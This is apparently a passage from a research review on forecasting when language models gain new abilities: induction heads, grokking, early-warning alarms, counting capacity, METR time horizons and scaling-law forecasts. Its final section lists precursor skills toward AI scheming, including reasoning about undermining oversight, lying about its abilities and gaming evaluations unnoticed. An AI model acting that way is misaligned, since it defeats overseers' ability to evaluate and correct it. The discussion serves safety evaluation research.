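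Researchers who attribute the jumps to the metric can accept all of this, using the complete task to define the event and the step score to forecast it. But most of the smooth curves come from looking back at models that had already succeeded. Wei and colleagues had smooth loss curves and couldn't tell from them where the scores would rise. In the exam results of Du and colleagues, even the probability of the right answer was no better than chance until the threshold, so tracking it would have given no early signal.

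The measure that kept changing in those experiments was the loss, which is about as general as a measure can be. To give a better warning than the loss, a narrow test would have to reveal something it doesn't, which is most likely when one ability lags behind the others. If all the abilities a task needs improve together, the task may still become possible quite suddenly, but a general measure would give much the same warning as a narrow one. Outsiders also have reason to use narrow tests because companies rarely publish the loss of their most advanced models, and loss figures from different companies wouldn't be comparable anyway.

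## Signals inside a model that precede a new ability during training

Besides tracking loss and test scores, a developer can search each checkpoint for the parts of a mechanism. If an ability needs two parts and one always forms first, that part is a precursor, and finding it could give a warning before any test detects the ability.

### Induction heads

The best-studied case is copying from earlier in a text. Suppose a model has read

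A B C A B

and has to predict the next token. C is a good guess, because C followed B last time. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, traced this skill to attention heads. Each attention layer runs several attention operations side by side, called heads, and each head has its own pattern of which tokens it takes information from. Copying needs two heads in different layers:

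1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each token a record of the token before it. The C now carries the information "preceded by B".
2. In a later layer, an induction head starts from the final B and looks for a token that carries "preceded by B". It finds the C.
3. The induction head copies C to the final position, which makes C the likely next token.

Without the previous-token head, the induction head has nothing to match against. A one-layer model can't combine the two heads this way, because a head can't use the output of another head in the same layer.

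The procedure works for any tokens, including nonsense. Olsson and colleagues argue that it is a major contributor to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to better predict later parts.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on models' internal mechanisms, that early in training the models gained nothing from having seen "A B" before. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. To test what caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to supply the previous-token head's contribution from the start. One-layer models then learned in context, which they otherwise never did, and deeper models did so sooner.

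### Grokking

Some small networks quickly get every training example right, stay near chance on new examples for a long time, and then suddenly succeed on those too. Researchers call this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in small transformers that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. They found that the trained networks represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, using trigonometric identities such as

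cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Once they knew the mechanism, they could measure how much of it was present at each checkpoint, a quantity they call a progress measure. It showed that the network first memorizes the training examples, then gradually builds the general mechanism, and finally removes what it memorized. Accuracy on new examples stays low through most of the building stage, so its sudden jump comes after a long, gradual change inside the network.

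The measure would have made a good warning, but the researchers could define it only after reverse-engineering a fully trained network. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence for internal warnings is retrospective in this way. Someone looking back knows that the ability arrived and can choose whichever signal happened to move before it.

### What counts as a warning

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) proposes stricter rules, under which the forecaster fixes the alarm's threshold in advance and the alarm can go off only once per run. Lead time is then measured in training steps, and the false-alarm rate is the share of runs without the ability in which the alarm goes off. Neither figure is enough to judge an alarm by itself, because an alarm that always goes off at step 1 has a long lead time, and one that goes off only when the ability appears has no false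 alarms.

Standard accuracy measures can hide the fact that a monitor's alarm comes too late. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on a failure within a single answer, in which a model repeats itself until it runs out of space. A rule based only on answer length identified the stuck answers almost perfectly, but not until the last token, too late to act. They therefore set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of normal validation answers triggered it, and compared its timing with random alarms, some of which come early by luck. On two of three models, probes of the model's internals typically went off 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition started, but on the third they mostly went off after it had started.

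### Forecasting induction one run at a time

To apply these rules to induction, Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which determine things like a network's starting values. Induction could not form in another 15 runs, ten of which used text without repetition and five of which used single-layer models.

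The alarm went off when a score for previous-token attention in the first layer reached 0.10. The ability counted as present when repetition improved the model's next-token prediction by 2 nats (about a sevenfold rise in probability) at two evaluations in a row. The rank correlation between when the alarm went off and when the ability appeared was 0.977, where 1 means both put the runs in the same order. The median lead time was 975 steps, about 15% of the training up to that point.

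An alarm based on training loss had the same correlation of 0.977, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, even with the best threshold Howe could find in hindsight. It detected the jump as it happened, which is enough to put the runs in the right order, so correlation alone doesn't show which alarm gives more warning.

The 30 runs were fairly similar, with induction arriving between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Someone who guessed the middle of that range every time would have been off by at most 875 steps. The alarm did much better, since a forecast interval only 300 steps wide was enough to contain the arrival in all 15 runs held back for testing. Howe then froze the rule and applied it to new kinds of runs:

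| Test | Arrivals within the forecast interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, new seeds | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

A fixed interval of this kind breaks when training slows down. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made the gap between alarm and ability 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size had a similar effect. The proportion was more stable. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically went off 84% of the way to the ability, so

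arrival step ≈ 1.19 × alarm step.

For example, if the alarm comes at step 5,000, this rule predicts that the ability will arrive near step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe noticed the pattern only after collecting the runs, but then tested it on five new runs with a learning rate the earlier ones hadn't used, and in all five the ability arrived within the predicted range. It is not known why the alarm comes about 84% of the way to the ability's arrival.

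### A language designed to cause false alarms

The runs without repetition triggered no alarms, which Howe had not expected. In that language, the next token depended only on the current one, so a previous-token head was useful only when there was something to copy. In many real texts, such a head would be useful for other reasons.

Howe therefore designed a language to trigger false alarms, in which the next token depended on the previous token as well as the current one. This made the previous-token head useful for ordinary prediction, so it formed whether or not the model could go on to learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten runs where induction was impossible.

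The fix was to require both a previous-token head and slightly better predictions on repeated text at the same evaluation. The head can form for another purpose, but then predictions on repeated text don't improve. A slight improvement can also appear briefly by itself, as it did in two of the ten runs where induction later formed. When both signals are present, the model is much more likely to be assembling the copying mechanism. The combined alarm never went off in the ten blocked runs. Across the ten runs where induction formed, the alarms went off in exactly the order that induction arrived, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps.

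Howe counts no false alarms in 33 blocked runs when each language has the right alarm, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. Using the alarm also requires someone who knows what else the precursor might be useful for.

Earlier experiments on grokking had shown that forecasts can easily fail when the training method changes. The forecaster that did best under normal conditions combined several signals and predicted grokking a median of 10,400 steps in advance. When Howe altered the training in ways that changed when grokking occurred, its lead time fell to zero. Another signal, which required no knowledge of the task, seemed to predict grokking 34,200 steps in advance, but it had mostly been detecting Howe's alterations and failed on new runs.

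### Waiting for the missing parts

*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) offers a theory of why a precursor can indicate when an ability will appear. Some abilities give no partial credit. Suppose a network must tell whether the number of 1s among five digits is odd or even. If it reads only four of the digits correctly, it still does no better than chance, so training does not reward it for getting close. The missing parts of such an ability have to form together, partly by chance. As with the steps of a long task, if each of m missing parts independently has probability p of being right in an attempt, the chance that all of them are right at once is p^m. The expected wait therefore grows exponentially with the number of missing parts, and the parts already in place don't affect it.

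To test this, Dong trained small networks in stages, so that they already had some of the parts a task needed. With three parts missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part task, 6,225 for a four-part task and 5,412 for a five-part task. These waits are close, as the theory predicts, but the uncertainty is large enough to hide a moderate difference.

Real models also typically lost most of an ability when one of the components it depended on was missing. Across seven abilities in Pythia models of three sizes, Dong found 32 cases in which an ability depended on at least two attention heads, and switched off one of those heads in each case. A median of 17% of the ability remained. If the heads contributed equally, between 50% and 83% should have remained. Switching off a random head had no effect.

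The same theory predicts that induction appears at a fixed multiple of the time the previous-token head takes to form. Dong estimated the multiple as 1.24 from five Pythia models, then used it to predict when induction would appear in six others. The median error was 5%, and all six predictions were within 25%. Using random heads instead of the previous-token head gave an error of 42.5%. OLMo-1B, from a different family, had almost exactly the same multiple. Howe found a similar multiple of 1.19, but the two used different thresholds, so part of the agreement may be luck.

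The 5% figure probably overstates how accurate the forecasts are. Induction appears between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has no public checkpoints. Dong estimated the dates by interpolation, so induction could have appeared anywhere in that gap. Five of the six test models were also versions of the same Pythia designs, trained on data without duplicates. Howe's experiments took frequent measurements and used many seeds, so they are better evidence that the timing of a single run can be forecast.

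In one of Dong's experiments, networks had to add up the last K tokens, and the number of training steps needed to learn this should have grown steeply with K. It rose from 300 at K = 2 to 1,738 at K = 3, then fell to about 950 at K = 5 and 6. When the previous token was itself such a sum, the network could double it and subtract one older token, a shortcut that has two parts however large K is. A forecast based on the number of parts in the intended method would have been about 300,000 steps for K = 6.

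The date an ability appears also depends on the training data. When Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on a mix of plain text and repeated passages, induction did not form in any of 12 runs with 26% repetition or less, but it formed in four of five runs with 28%. As with Li and Webb's results on binding, a developer can change the date by changing the data, even after a warning signal has appeared.

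### Does the precursor have a precursor?

The previous-token head may itself form without an earlier signal. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) studied one-layer networks that learn only to copy the previous token, and compared networks trained on different amounts of data. With standard attention, copying appeared abruptly once the training set reached about 300 sequences, and in their theory no signal precedes it. The copying pattern sharpened gradually in networks with linear attention, a simplified form, so a monitor could have tracked it.

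Dong's dating of induction doesn't really conflict with this result, although Dong presents it as a counterexample. Lavie and colleagues describe how the first part of the mechanism forms, and Dong predicts the whole mechanism once that part exists. If both are right, a warning can't begin before the first part appears.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied ten runs of each of five Pythia models. Runs of the same size learned to continue a repeated sequence at very different times, and some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared when several attention heads acquired the right patterns. Copying those patterns into the previous checkpoint produced most of the ability there. Nobody could have predicted the timing from the training settings, but it may become predictable after some of the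 patterns have formed.

### A signal that doesn't depend on a known mechanism

Previous-token heads are useful as an alarm because researchers already understand induction. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, tested a more general signal called RankMe. It estimates how many independent directions a model uses when it represents a set of examples:

RankMe = exp(−Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ),

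where sᵢ is the share of the i-th direction. Four directions with equal shares give 4. If one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2.

Billa trained models of six sizes on eight tasks, such as sorting and addition, at three levels of difficulty, and the models learned 142 of the 144 combinations. In every task, RankMe fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps or so and then recovered. For addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, the fall always came before the model could do the task. The models learned the easier tasks during the fall, so for those tasks it gave no advance warning.

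This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because RankMe fell at about the same time for every task. The drop was bound to come before anything the models learned much later, and a fixed time in training would have given the same warning. The drop also didn't predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first. Only two combinations were not learned, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about false alarms.

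A test on larger models does appear to contain one. On a logical deduction task, RankMe fell and recovered within the first 1,000 steps in both Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-410M. Pythia-2.8B was still at 0% accuracy at step 10,000 but reached 50% at the end of training. Pythia-410M peaked at 28% and then dropped to 4%.

Two other measurements from the same study seem more promising. Log-probability reached its midpoint 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. Accuracy was usually between 0% and 15% at the log-probability midpoint. This supports the argument that a smoother metric can reveal progress sooner. But if the midpoint is halfway between a run's first and last values, nobody can locate it until the run is over.

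Billa also trained probes to read the right answer from the models' activations. Just before the smallest model learned to reverse five digits, it got 2% of the answers right, while the probe got 83% of the tokens right. These figures exaggerate the gap, because the model's answer counted only if all five digits were right. A probe with 83% accuracy per digit would get all five right about 39% of the time if its errors were independent. Some of the probe's success also comes from its own training. Even so, the activations contained information about the answer before the model could use it.

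### Within one run and across generations

These are all forecasts of when a model will gain an ability during a single training run, with its data and design fixed. Forecasting from a narrow limit tracked across releases is different, because the architecture, the data and the amount of training can all change between measurements.

Forecasts within a run are mainly useful to the developer, who has the checkpoints and can pause training. The notice they give depends on when the ability arrives. If the 84% proportion held in a 100-day training run, an ability that arrived on the last day would come with about 16 days' notice. An ability that arrived as early as induction did in the Pythia models, within the first 1% of training, would come with a few hours' notice.

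Outsiders usually see only finished models. If the proportion also held across generations, a model that had just acquired the precursor would need only about 1.2 times as much training to acquire the ability. Successive generations often differ by more than that, so the precursor and the ability would tend to appear in the same release, which is the worst case Barnett and Thiergart described.

Some results carry over from smaller models to larger ones. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned each ability earlier on average and failed less often. With the repeated sequence, all ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters. The share of small runs that succeed could therefore be a useful indicator, but a single small model that fails may just have had an unlucky seed. Design choices also affect timing. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*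 (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the length of the training texts, so doubling the length would quadruple the time.

The most direct forecast across model sizes uses a 2024 method that Barez and colleagues describe. Researchers train small models further on the task they want to forecast, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than usual. By measuring how this shift depends on the amount of extra data, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation, a larger range than the factor of 1.2. The method doesn't require looking inside the model or knowing the mechanism.

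### When nobody knows the mechanism

For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows which parts of the model they depend on. Howe and Dong both scored their forecasts only on induction, an ability whose precursor was already known, in models with at most about a billion parameters.

Dong's procedure for finding new precursors takes a checkpoint from just after an ability appears, switches off each head in turn to see which ones the ability depends on, and then goes back through earlier checkpoints to see which of those heads formed first. It recovered the known mechanism in 10 of 11 trials. But it works only for a short time after the ability appears. By the end of training, the models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters had backup heads for copying, so no single head was necessary.

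The procedure also needs a model that already has the ability. If no model can carry out an attack yet, researchers would have to use a small model trained on a simplified version of it and hope that a large model builds the ability from the same parts. The shortcut in the addition task shows how that could go wrong even in a tiny network.

Measuring false alarms would also be hard, because a developer trains its largest model once, with no matching run in which the dangerous ability can't form. Howe suggests making such runs by removing the training data that the ability depends on, and considers a collection of them the most practical thing developers could take from this work. Developers could do this with little compute on small models, though the false-alarm rate might differ in a large one.

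State tracking and binding are at least partly understood, so researchers could look for their parts during training. But both are useful for ordinary programming and writing, so a model will probably acquire them whether or not it is about to become dangerous. An alarm based on either one would have the same problem as an alarm based on the previous-token head in the trap language. The fix there was to add an early sign of the ability itself. For cyberattacks, that would mean testing whether the model can already complete part of an attack, which evaluators can do without looking inside the model.

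## Whether narrow scores predict broad ability

A narrow test is useful to outsiders, who have only the scores of released models, if it improves their forecasts. The best evidence on this comes from the counting study by Dai and Fan at Stanford, which compares one narrow score with dozens of broader benchmarks.

### Measuring counting capacity

Counting capacity is the length up to which a model can usually count a row of identical items exactly. To measure it, Dai and Fan ask the model to count once at every length, starting from one item, without tools. They then find the length that best separates the mostly right answers from the mostly wrong ones. The first wrong answer would be a poor measure, because in 284 of 296 measurements the model answered correctly again at some greater length.

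Accuracy drops abruptly. Claude Fable 5, for example, was mostly right at 313 items and mostly wrong by 345. Repeated scans of one model usually agree to within several percent, but single scans can differ by 20% to 30%, so small differences between models mean little. The wrong answers are distinctive enough to identify a model. When Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude models sold by one reseller, all eight gave the same pattern, and the operator confirmed that they were all the same model.

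Dai and Fan reported results for 126 model variants in the May 2026 version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*. They accepted approximate answers as long as the average error over 16 nearby lengths stayed below 5%. In the current version, they cover 205 models and count only exact answers as correct.

### What happens when a model loses count

In the May version, models seemed to count by stepping through a limited set of internal states, like someone counting on their fingers, and to guess once the states ran out. The paper concluded that they don't apply the rule "add one". The main evidence came from Gemma 3 27B, where one direction in the activations tracked the count closely but stopped doing so when the model began to fail.

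Newer experiments on six open models, however, show that when a row exceeds a model's capacity, its early layers still carry a weak signal of the total. In the last layer, that signal falls as the true count rises. The model therefore retains some information about the count that does not reach its answer. Dai and Fan also replaced the internal states of the last eight to twelve items with states from a row of a different length. In 26 of 51 test cases across three models, the model continued exactly from the other row's count.

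When the same replacement was tried in one model on a task with swapped objects, the reported locations moved toward those of the other history in 28% to 59% of questions, depending on the setting, compared with 13% to 39% for a dummy replacement. This is modest evidence that a model stores a count and a changing situation in similar ways.

Another early claim has weakened. The May version reported that reasoning and coding questions disrupted counting more than control tasks did, and inferred that these questions and counting compete for one limited resource. When Dai and Fan later ran a similar experiment with two models and five scans per condition, only one extra task per model still lowered the count. In one of the two models, they couldn't distinguish this effect from that of a control task of the same length.

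### The general-ability confound

Because newer models are better at nearly everything, a narrow score can correlate strongly with a dangerous ability even if the two skills are unrelated.

Partial correlation is the usual way to check for this. It measures how closely two scores are related once a third has been held fixed. If x is the narrow score, y the target ability and z general ability, then

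r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz × r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)).

In an invented example, a narrow score correlates at 0.70 with the target and at 0.80 with general ability, and general ability correlates at 0.85 with the target. The partial correlation between the narrow score and the target, controlling for general ability, has a numerator of 0.70 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.02 and a denominator of about 0.32, which gives about 0.06. General ability therefore accounts for almost all of the 0.70 correlation.

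A narrow skill can matter even if its score predicts almost nothing after controlling for a general benchmark score. If state tracking helps with most benchmarks, the general score already includes its effect, and controlling for that score removes it. But a forecaster who has the general score would still gain little from the narrow test.

Errors in the general score can also make the narrow test seem more informative than it is. Suppose the general score in the example correlates at only 0.95 with true general ability. The two correlations that involve it shrink to about 0.76 and 0.81, and the partial correlation rises above 0.2 only because the control is inaccurate.

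### What counting adds to a general score

Dai and Fan used rank correlations to compare counting capacity with scores on 66 public benchmarks. They measured general ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks.

| Compared with counting capacity | Correlation | After controlling for general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Balrog, a test of playing games | 0.87 (16 models) | 0.07 (13 models) |
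| WeirdML, unusual machine-learning tasks | 0.80 (49 models) | 0.30 (43 models) |
| METR time horizon | 0.78 (27 models) | 0.74 (24 models) |
| Total number of parameters | 0.69 (103 models) | not reported |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.66 (103 models) | – |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 0.60 | explained by general ability |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 0.31 | not reported |
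| Humanity's Last Exam, expert knowledge | 0.24 | not reported |

Balrog had the highest correlation of all, but it almost disappeared after accounting for the confound. The time horizon is the exception. One of 66 benchmarks could stand out by luck, but after correcting for this, the probability of such a strong result by chance was still below 0.004.

Dai and Fan measured how much counting capacity would improve a forecast, which a correlation doesn't show. They predicted the time horizons of each company's models from the models of all the other companies. The general index alone explained 81% of the variation, and adding counting capacity raised this to 90%. When they repeated the analysis on random resamples of the models, the gain was typically 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −24 to 30. The data are therefore compatible with a useful improvement, no improvement, or a worse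 forecast.

Across the 24 models in the published list, the general index ranks the time horizons better (0.90) than counting does (0.83). The index and the time horizon differ most in how they rank one DeepSeek model, which scores 146.5 on the index. A close relative with a longer time horizon scores only 137.1, so the first figure may be a mismatched entry. Without that model, the partial correlation falls from 0.74 to about 0.63, and the corrected probability of a chance result rises to roughly 0.1. Dropping a model after seeing the results is questionable, but a finding that depends this much on one entry is a weak basis for a forecast.

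A forecaster follows successive releases, and there the counting scores look much less useful. These are the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus models:

| Model | Counting capacity | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 627 | 100 minutes |
| Opus 4.1 | 580 | 101 minutes |
| Opus 4.5 | 620 | 293 minutes |
| Opus 4.6 | 622 | 719 minutes |
| Opus 4.7 | 158 | not in the comparison |
| Opus 4.8 | 133 | not in the comparison |
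| Opus 5 | 179 | not in the comparison |

The time horizon grew sevenfold while counting capacity hardly changed, and then counting capacity fell by three quarters in a single release. It fell similarly in OpenAI's models, from 208 items for GPT-5.4 to 105 for GPT-5.5 and 96 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone using counting capacity to predict the time horizon would have expected no progress in the first period and a decline in the second.

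### Does state tracking follow counting?

If counting measures a general ability to keep track of things, models that count further should also be able to follow more swaps of objects between locations. Dai and Fan tested this on 33 models, fixing their predictions and analysis in advance. Four objects start in four locations, and the model reads a list of swaps and then has to locate one object. The question is always about an object moved in the last swap, so models can't earn easy points as they can on untouched boxes in the boxes task. A model's tracking capacity is the largest number of swaps it can usually follow correctly.

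With reasoning turned off, tracking capacity correlated with counting capacity at 0.66 across 22 models, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.90. Among the 18 models with a general ability index score, the correlation was 0.65 after controlling for that score. Most of the relationship comes from differences between companies. Anthropic's five models had unusually high capacities for both tasks. Without them the correlation was 0.31, and it fell to −0.01 after also dropping models that couldn't track reliably at any length. OpenAI's models all lost track after four to seven swaps, although their counting capacities ranged from 25 to 210.

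Reasoning improved tracking much more than counting. Among 13 models that can run with reasoning on or off, 12 tracked further with it on, by a median factor of 4.6, while counting capacity rose by 7%. GPT-5.4 went from tracking 4 swaps to about 300, though the second figure is very uncertain. With reasoning on, the correlation between tracking and counting fell to 0.31, with an interval that included zero.

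Tracking capacity was also a poor guide to the time horizon. The correlation was 0.44 across 14 models with reasoning off and 0.39 across 17 models with reasoning on. With so few models, neither figure is distinguishable from zero. This is a problem for the idea that long tasks depend on state tracking, because the argument for that idea is more direct than the argument that they depend on counting. Counting may be related to the time horizon for some other reason, such as differences in how companies train their models.

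### Extending the time-horizon trend

The simplest alternative to a narrow test is to plot METR's time horizon against release dates and extend the line. The estimated slope depends on which tasks and period are used. According to METR (2026), a revised set of tasks in January reduced the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, while the estimate for the whole record stayed at about 196 days.

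*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a forecast based on the time-horizon trend. In mid-January 2026 the longest time horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 to allow for faster recent progress. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after the model with the five-hour horizon. Even at the faster rate of one doubling every 131 days, that increase should have taken about five and a half months.

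The new estimate also had a wide 95% interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. A forecaster couldn't tell whether the time horizon had barely moved or had grown thirteenfold. Narrow tests have an advantage here because a program can easily make them longer.

METR's time horizon trend is more robust than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the assumptions about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a consistent error as large as the differences between individual people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people on the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested and could change the doubling time too.

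Equal steps in time horizon may not be equal steps in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the systems. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A small gain in ability could therefore produce a large jump in time horizon in the first range.

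METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A time horizon measured on tasks a program can check may therefore poorly predict performance on less well-defined work.

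### Forecasting through a general score

Observational scaling laws use the general-ability confound to predict benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed the method in 2024. From a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks, it finds the single number that best summarizes how the models differ, called the first principal component. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) recount in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* that this number explains about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores. An S-shaped curve then converts it into a predicted score on each benchmark. The original method uses three components rather than one, and it can predict scores for a new family of models only after someone has tested that family on several benchmarks.

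If one number explains 80% of the variance, a narrow test can add information only about the remaining 20%, part of which is noise.

Pimpale and colleagues turned this into a forecast by date. Their one-step methods predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date or training compute. Their two-step methods first predict a general score and then use it to predict the benchmark. The general score is either the first principal component or an Elo rating, which comes from people choosing between two models' answers. They fitted each method to older models and tested it on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for the best models of each period, in percentage points:

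| Starting from | Directly to the benchmark | Through the Elo rating | Through the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecast used only the release date and a general score, with no theory of what the models lacked. However, some test periods were as short as two months, and few models counted as the best of their time. For Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that well-equipped models would reach 90% around December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029.

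Tools and prompts can matter more than the choice of forecasting method. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with a simple setup and 62.2% with the best public one.

### Forecasting from the task itself

Other methods measure progress on the target task before a model can complete it. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, run a model on an expert's written solution and record how well it predicts each token. They combine these predictions into 80 measures, some of which give extra weight to rare words or to places where the model's predictions are uncertain. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still predict the right next step when given the steps before it.

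To test whether a combination of measures can predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, researchers chose one using four benchmarks and used it to rank 18 models on two others. The average rank correlation with the true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text. In a second experiment, they used the first 80,000 training steps of one model to predict its scores after 1.4 million steps. The average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for those from compute, but the method was the most accurate on only five of the ten benchmarks. Nobody has yet shown that it works for agents carrying out long tasks.

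Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed the method of training small models further on the target task to make an ability appear early. It is meant for the hardest case, in which every existing model still scores at chance. They describe a model's score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's loss, B is the score at chance, A is the rate of improvement and E is the loss at which improvement starts. With D training examples, that starting point moves according to

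E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are numbers fitted to the results. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to small models trained on different numbers of examples. They then extended it down to the handful of examples that a prompt can hold, which gives the loss at which an ordinary model should acquire the ability.

On four benchmarks where the answer was already known, the predictions were within 0.1 of the true loss. In some cases, the method could predict across a fourfold increase in compute. If training compute doubles every nine months, a rate Pimpale and colleagues cite, that gives about a year and a half of warning.

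### What a fair contest would need

These results can't be ranked because they use different targets and error measures, and because forecasting one training run is much easier than forecasting the whole industry. None of the rivals' backtests included a narrow score.

A fair contest would start with a cut-off date, such as the end of 2025, and a target, such as the time horizons of all models released in 2026. Every method could use only the models and scores available by the cut-off date. The judges would measure the error of a baseline forecast that used release dates and a general index, then the error of the same forecast with the narrow score added. The difference between the two errors would be the narrow score's contribution.

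Dai and Fan's comparison falls short of this. They held out companies instead of later years, so their method could use newer models to predict older ones. They also used each model's counting capacity to predict the same model's time horizon. That could save an evaluator some expensive testing, but it gives no warning before the model exists. Today's narrow score would give such a warning only if it predicted the next generation's performance better than today's time horizon does.

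The small number of models is a serious obstacle. With 24 models, the typical gain from counting was 6 percentage points, with an uncertainty of about ±27. Uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so detecting a gain that small would take about 500 models, and METR has measured only a few dozen. Researchers could get larger samples by using targets that are cheaper to measure, such as medium-length tasks given to many open models, and then check whether the result also holds for the most advanced models.

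Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 can't count nearly as far as their predecessors. If counting capacity limits long tasks, these models should have shorter time horizons than their general scores and release dates would suggest. Testing this would be informative and would require only these three additional models.

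## Whether narrow limits can warn of dangerous capabilities

Tests of counting and state tracking start from a known weakness in existing models. Safety evaluators often start instead from a dangerous capability and ask what a model would have to learn first. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) use the term "precursory capabilities" for the simpler skills that a dangerous action requires. If a narrow limit keeps models from acquiring one of these skills, its removal could serve as a warning.

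### Precursory capabilities

Their example is a thief who wants to empty a vault. The thief has to know how to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, good hand-eye coordination and an understanding of how locks work. An even more basic requirement is being able to see or feel the vault. The idea comes from event trees, diagrams that nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold.

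Pistillo and Stix arrange these skills in zones that lead toward a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Their worked example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. These are some of the skills they list, starting with the ones furthest from the red line:

1. The model can reason about itself and about the fact that others can affect it.
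2. It can reason about others having power over it, and about its goals being different from theirs.
3. It can reason about the need to undermine their oversight.
4. It can achieve goals covertly and lie about its abilities or goals.
5. It can do this even under strong oversight.
6. It can game evaluations without anyone noticing.

A model can't reason about undermining people's oversight, for example, unless it can reason about people affecting it. The list also shows that testing for precursors stops working once a model can lie about its abilities, because failing a test is then only weak evidence that the model lacks the skill. Any useful warning has to come before that point.

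State tracking and binding would sit near the start of most such lists, because so many tasks use them. Pistillo and Stix make a similar point about the thief: hand-eye coordination is useful for a great many actions, while lock-picking unlocks more specific ones. A short calculation shows how much this matters for a warning. Let D be the dangerous capability and S a skill that every model with D must have. Then Bayes' rule gives

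P(D given S) = P(D) / P(S).

Suppose the dangerous capability requires a certain skill, and 5% of models have the capability. If 10% of models have the skill, half of those also have the capability. If 90% have the skill, only 5.6% of those have the capability, so finding the skill in a model barely raises an evaluator's estimate that the model is dangerous. Tracking a few swaps with written reasoning is now a common skill of this kind. Tracking several hundred is still rare, so finding that skill could be more informative, provided that the dangerous task requires it.

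### How company frameworks differ

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, for instance, describes a fully developed ability to attack hardened systems, not the skills a model would learn first. Pistillo and Stix object that such thresholds cover only some of the warning signs, differ from company to company, and needn't be causally connected.

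The contrast is only partial. By their account, Anthropic's framework in 2024 listed "simpler precursors" to dangerous autonomy, including exploiting software flaws, accumulating resources and self-replication. OpenAI's similar list began with problem solving and an understanding of programming. Nothing on either list was as narrow as state tracking. Anthropic also built in a safety margin by requiring a report on each model to attest that the model was "sufficiently far" from the relevant thresholds.

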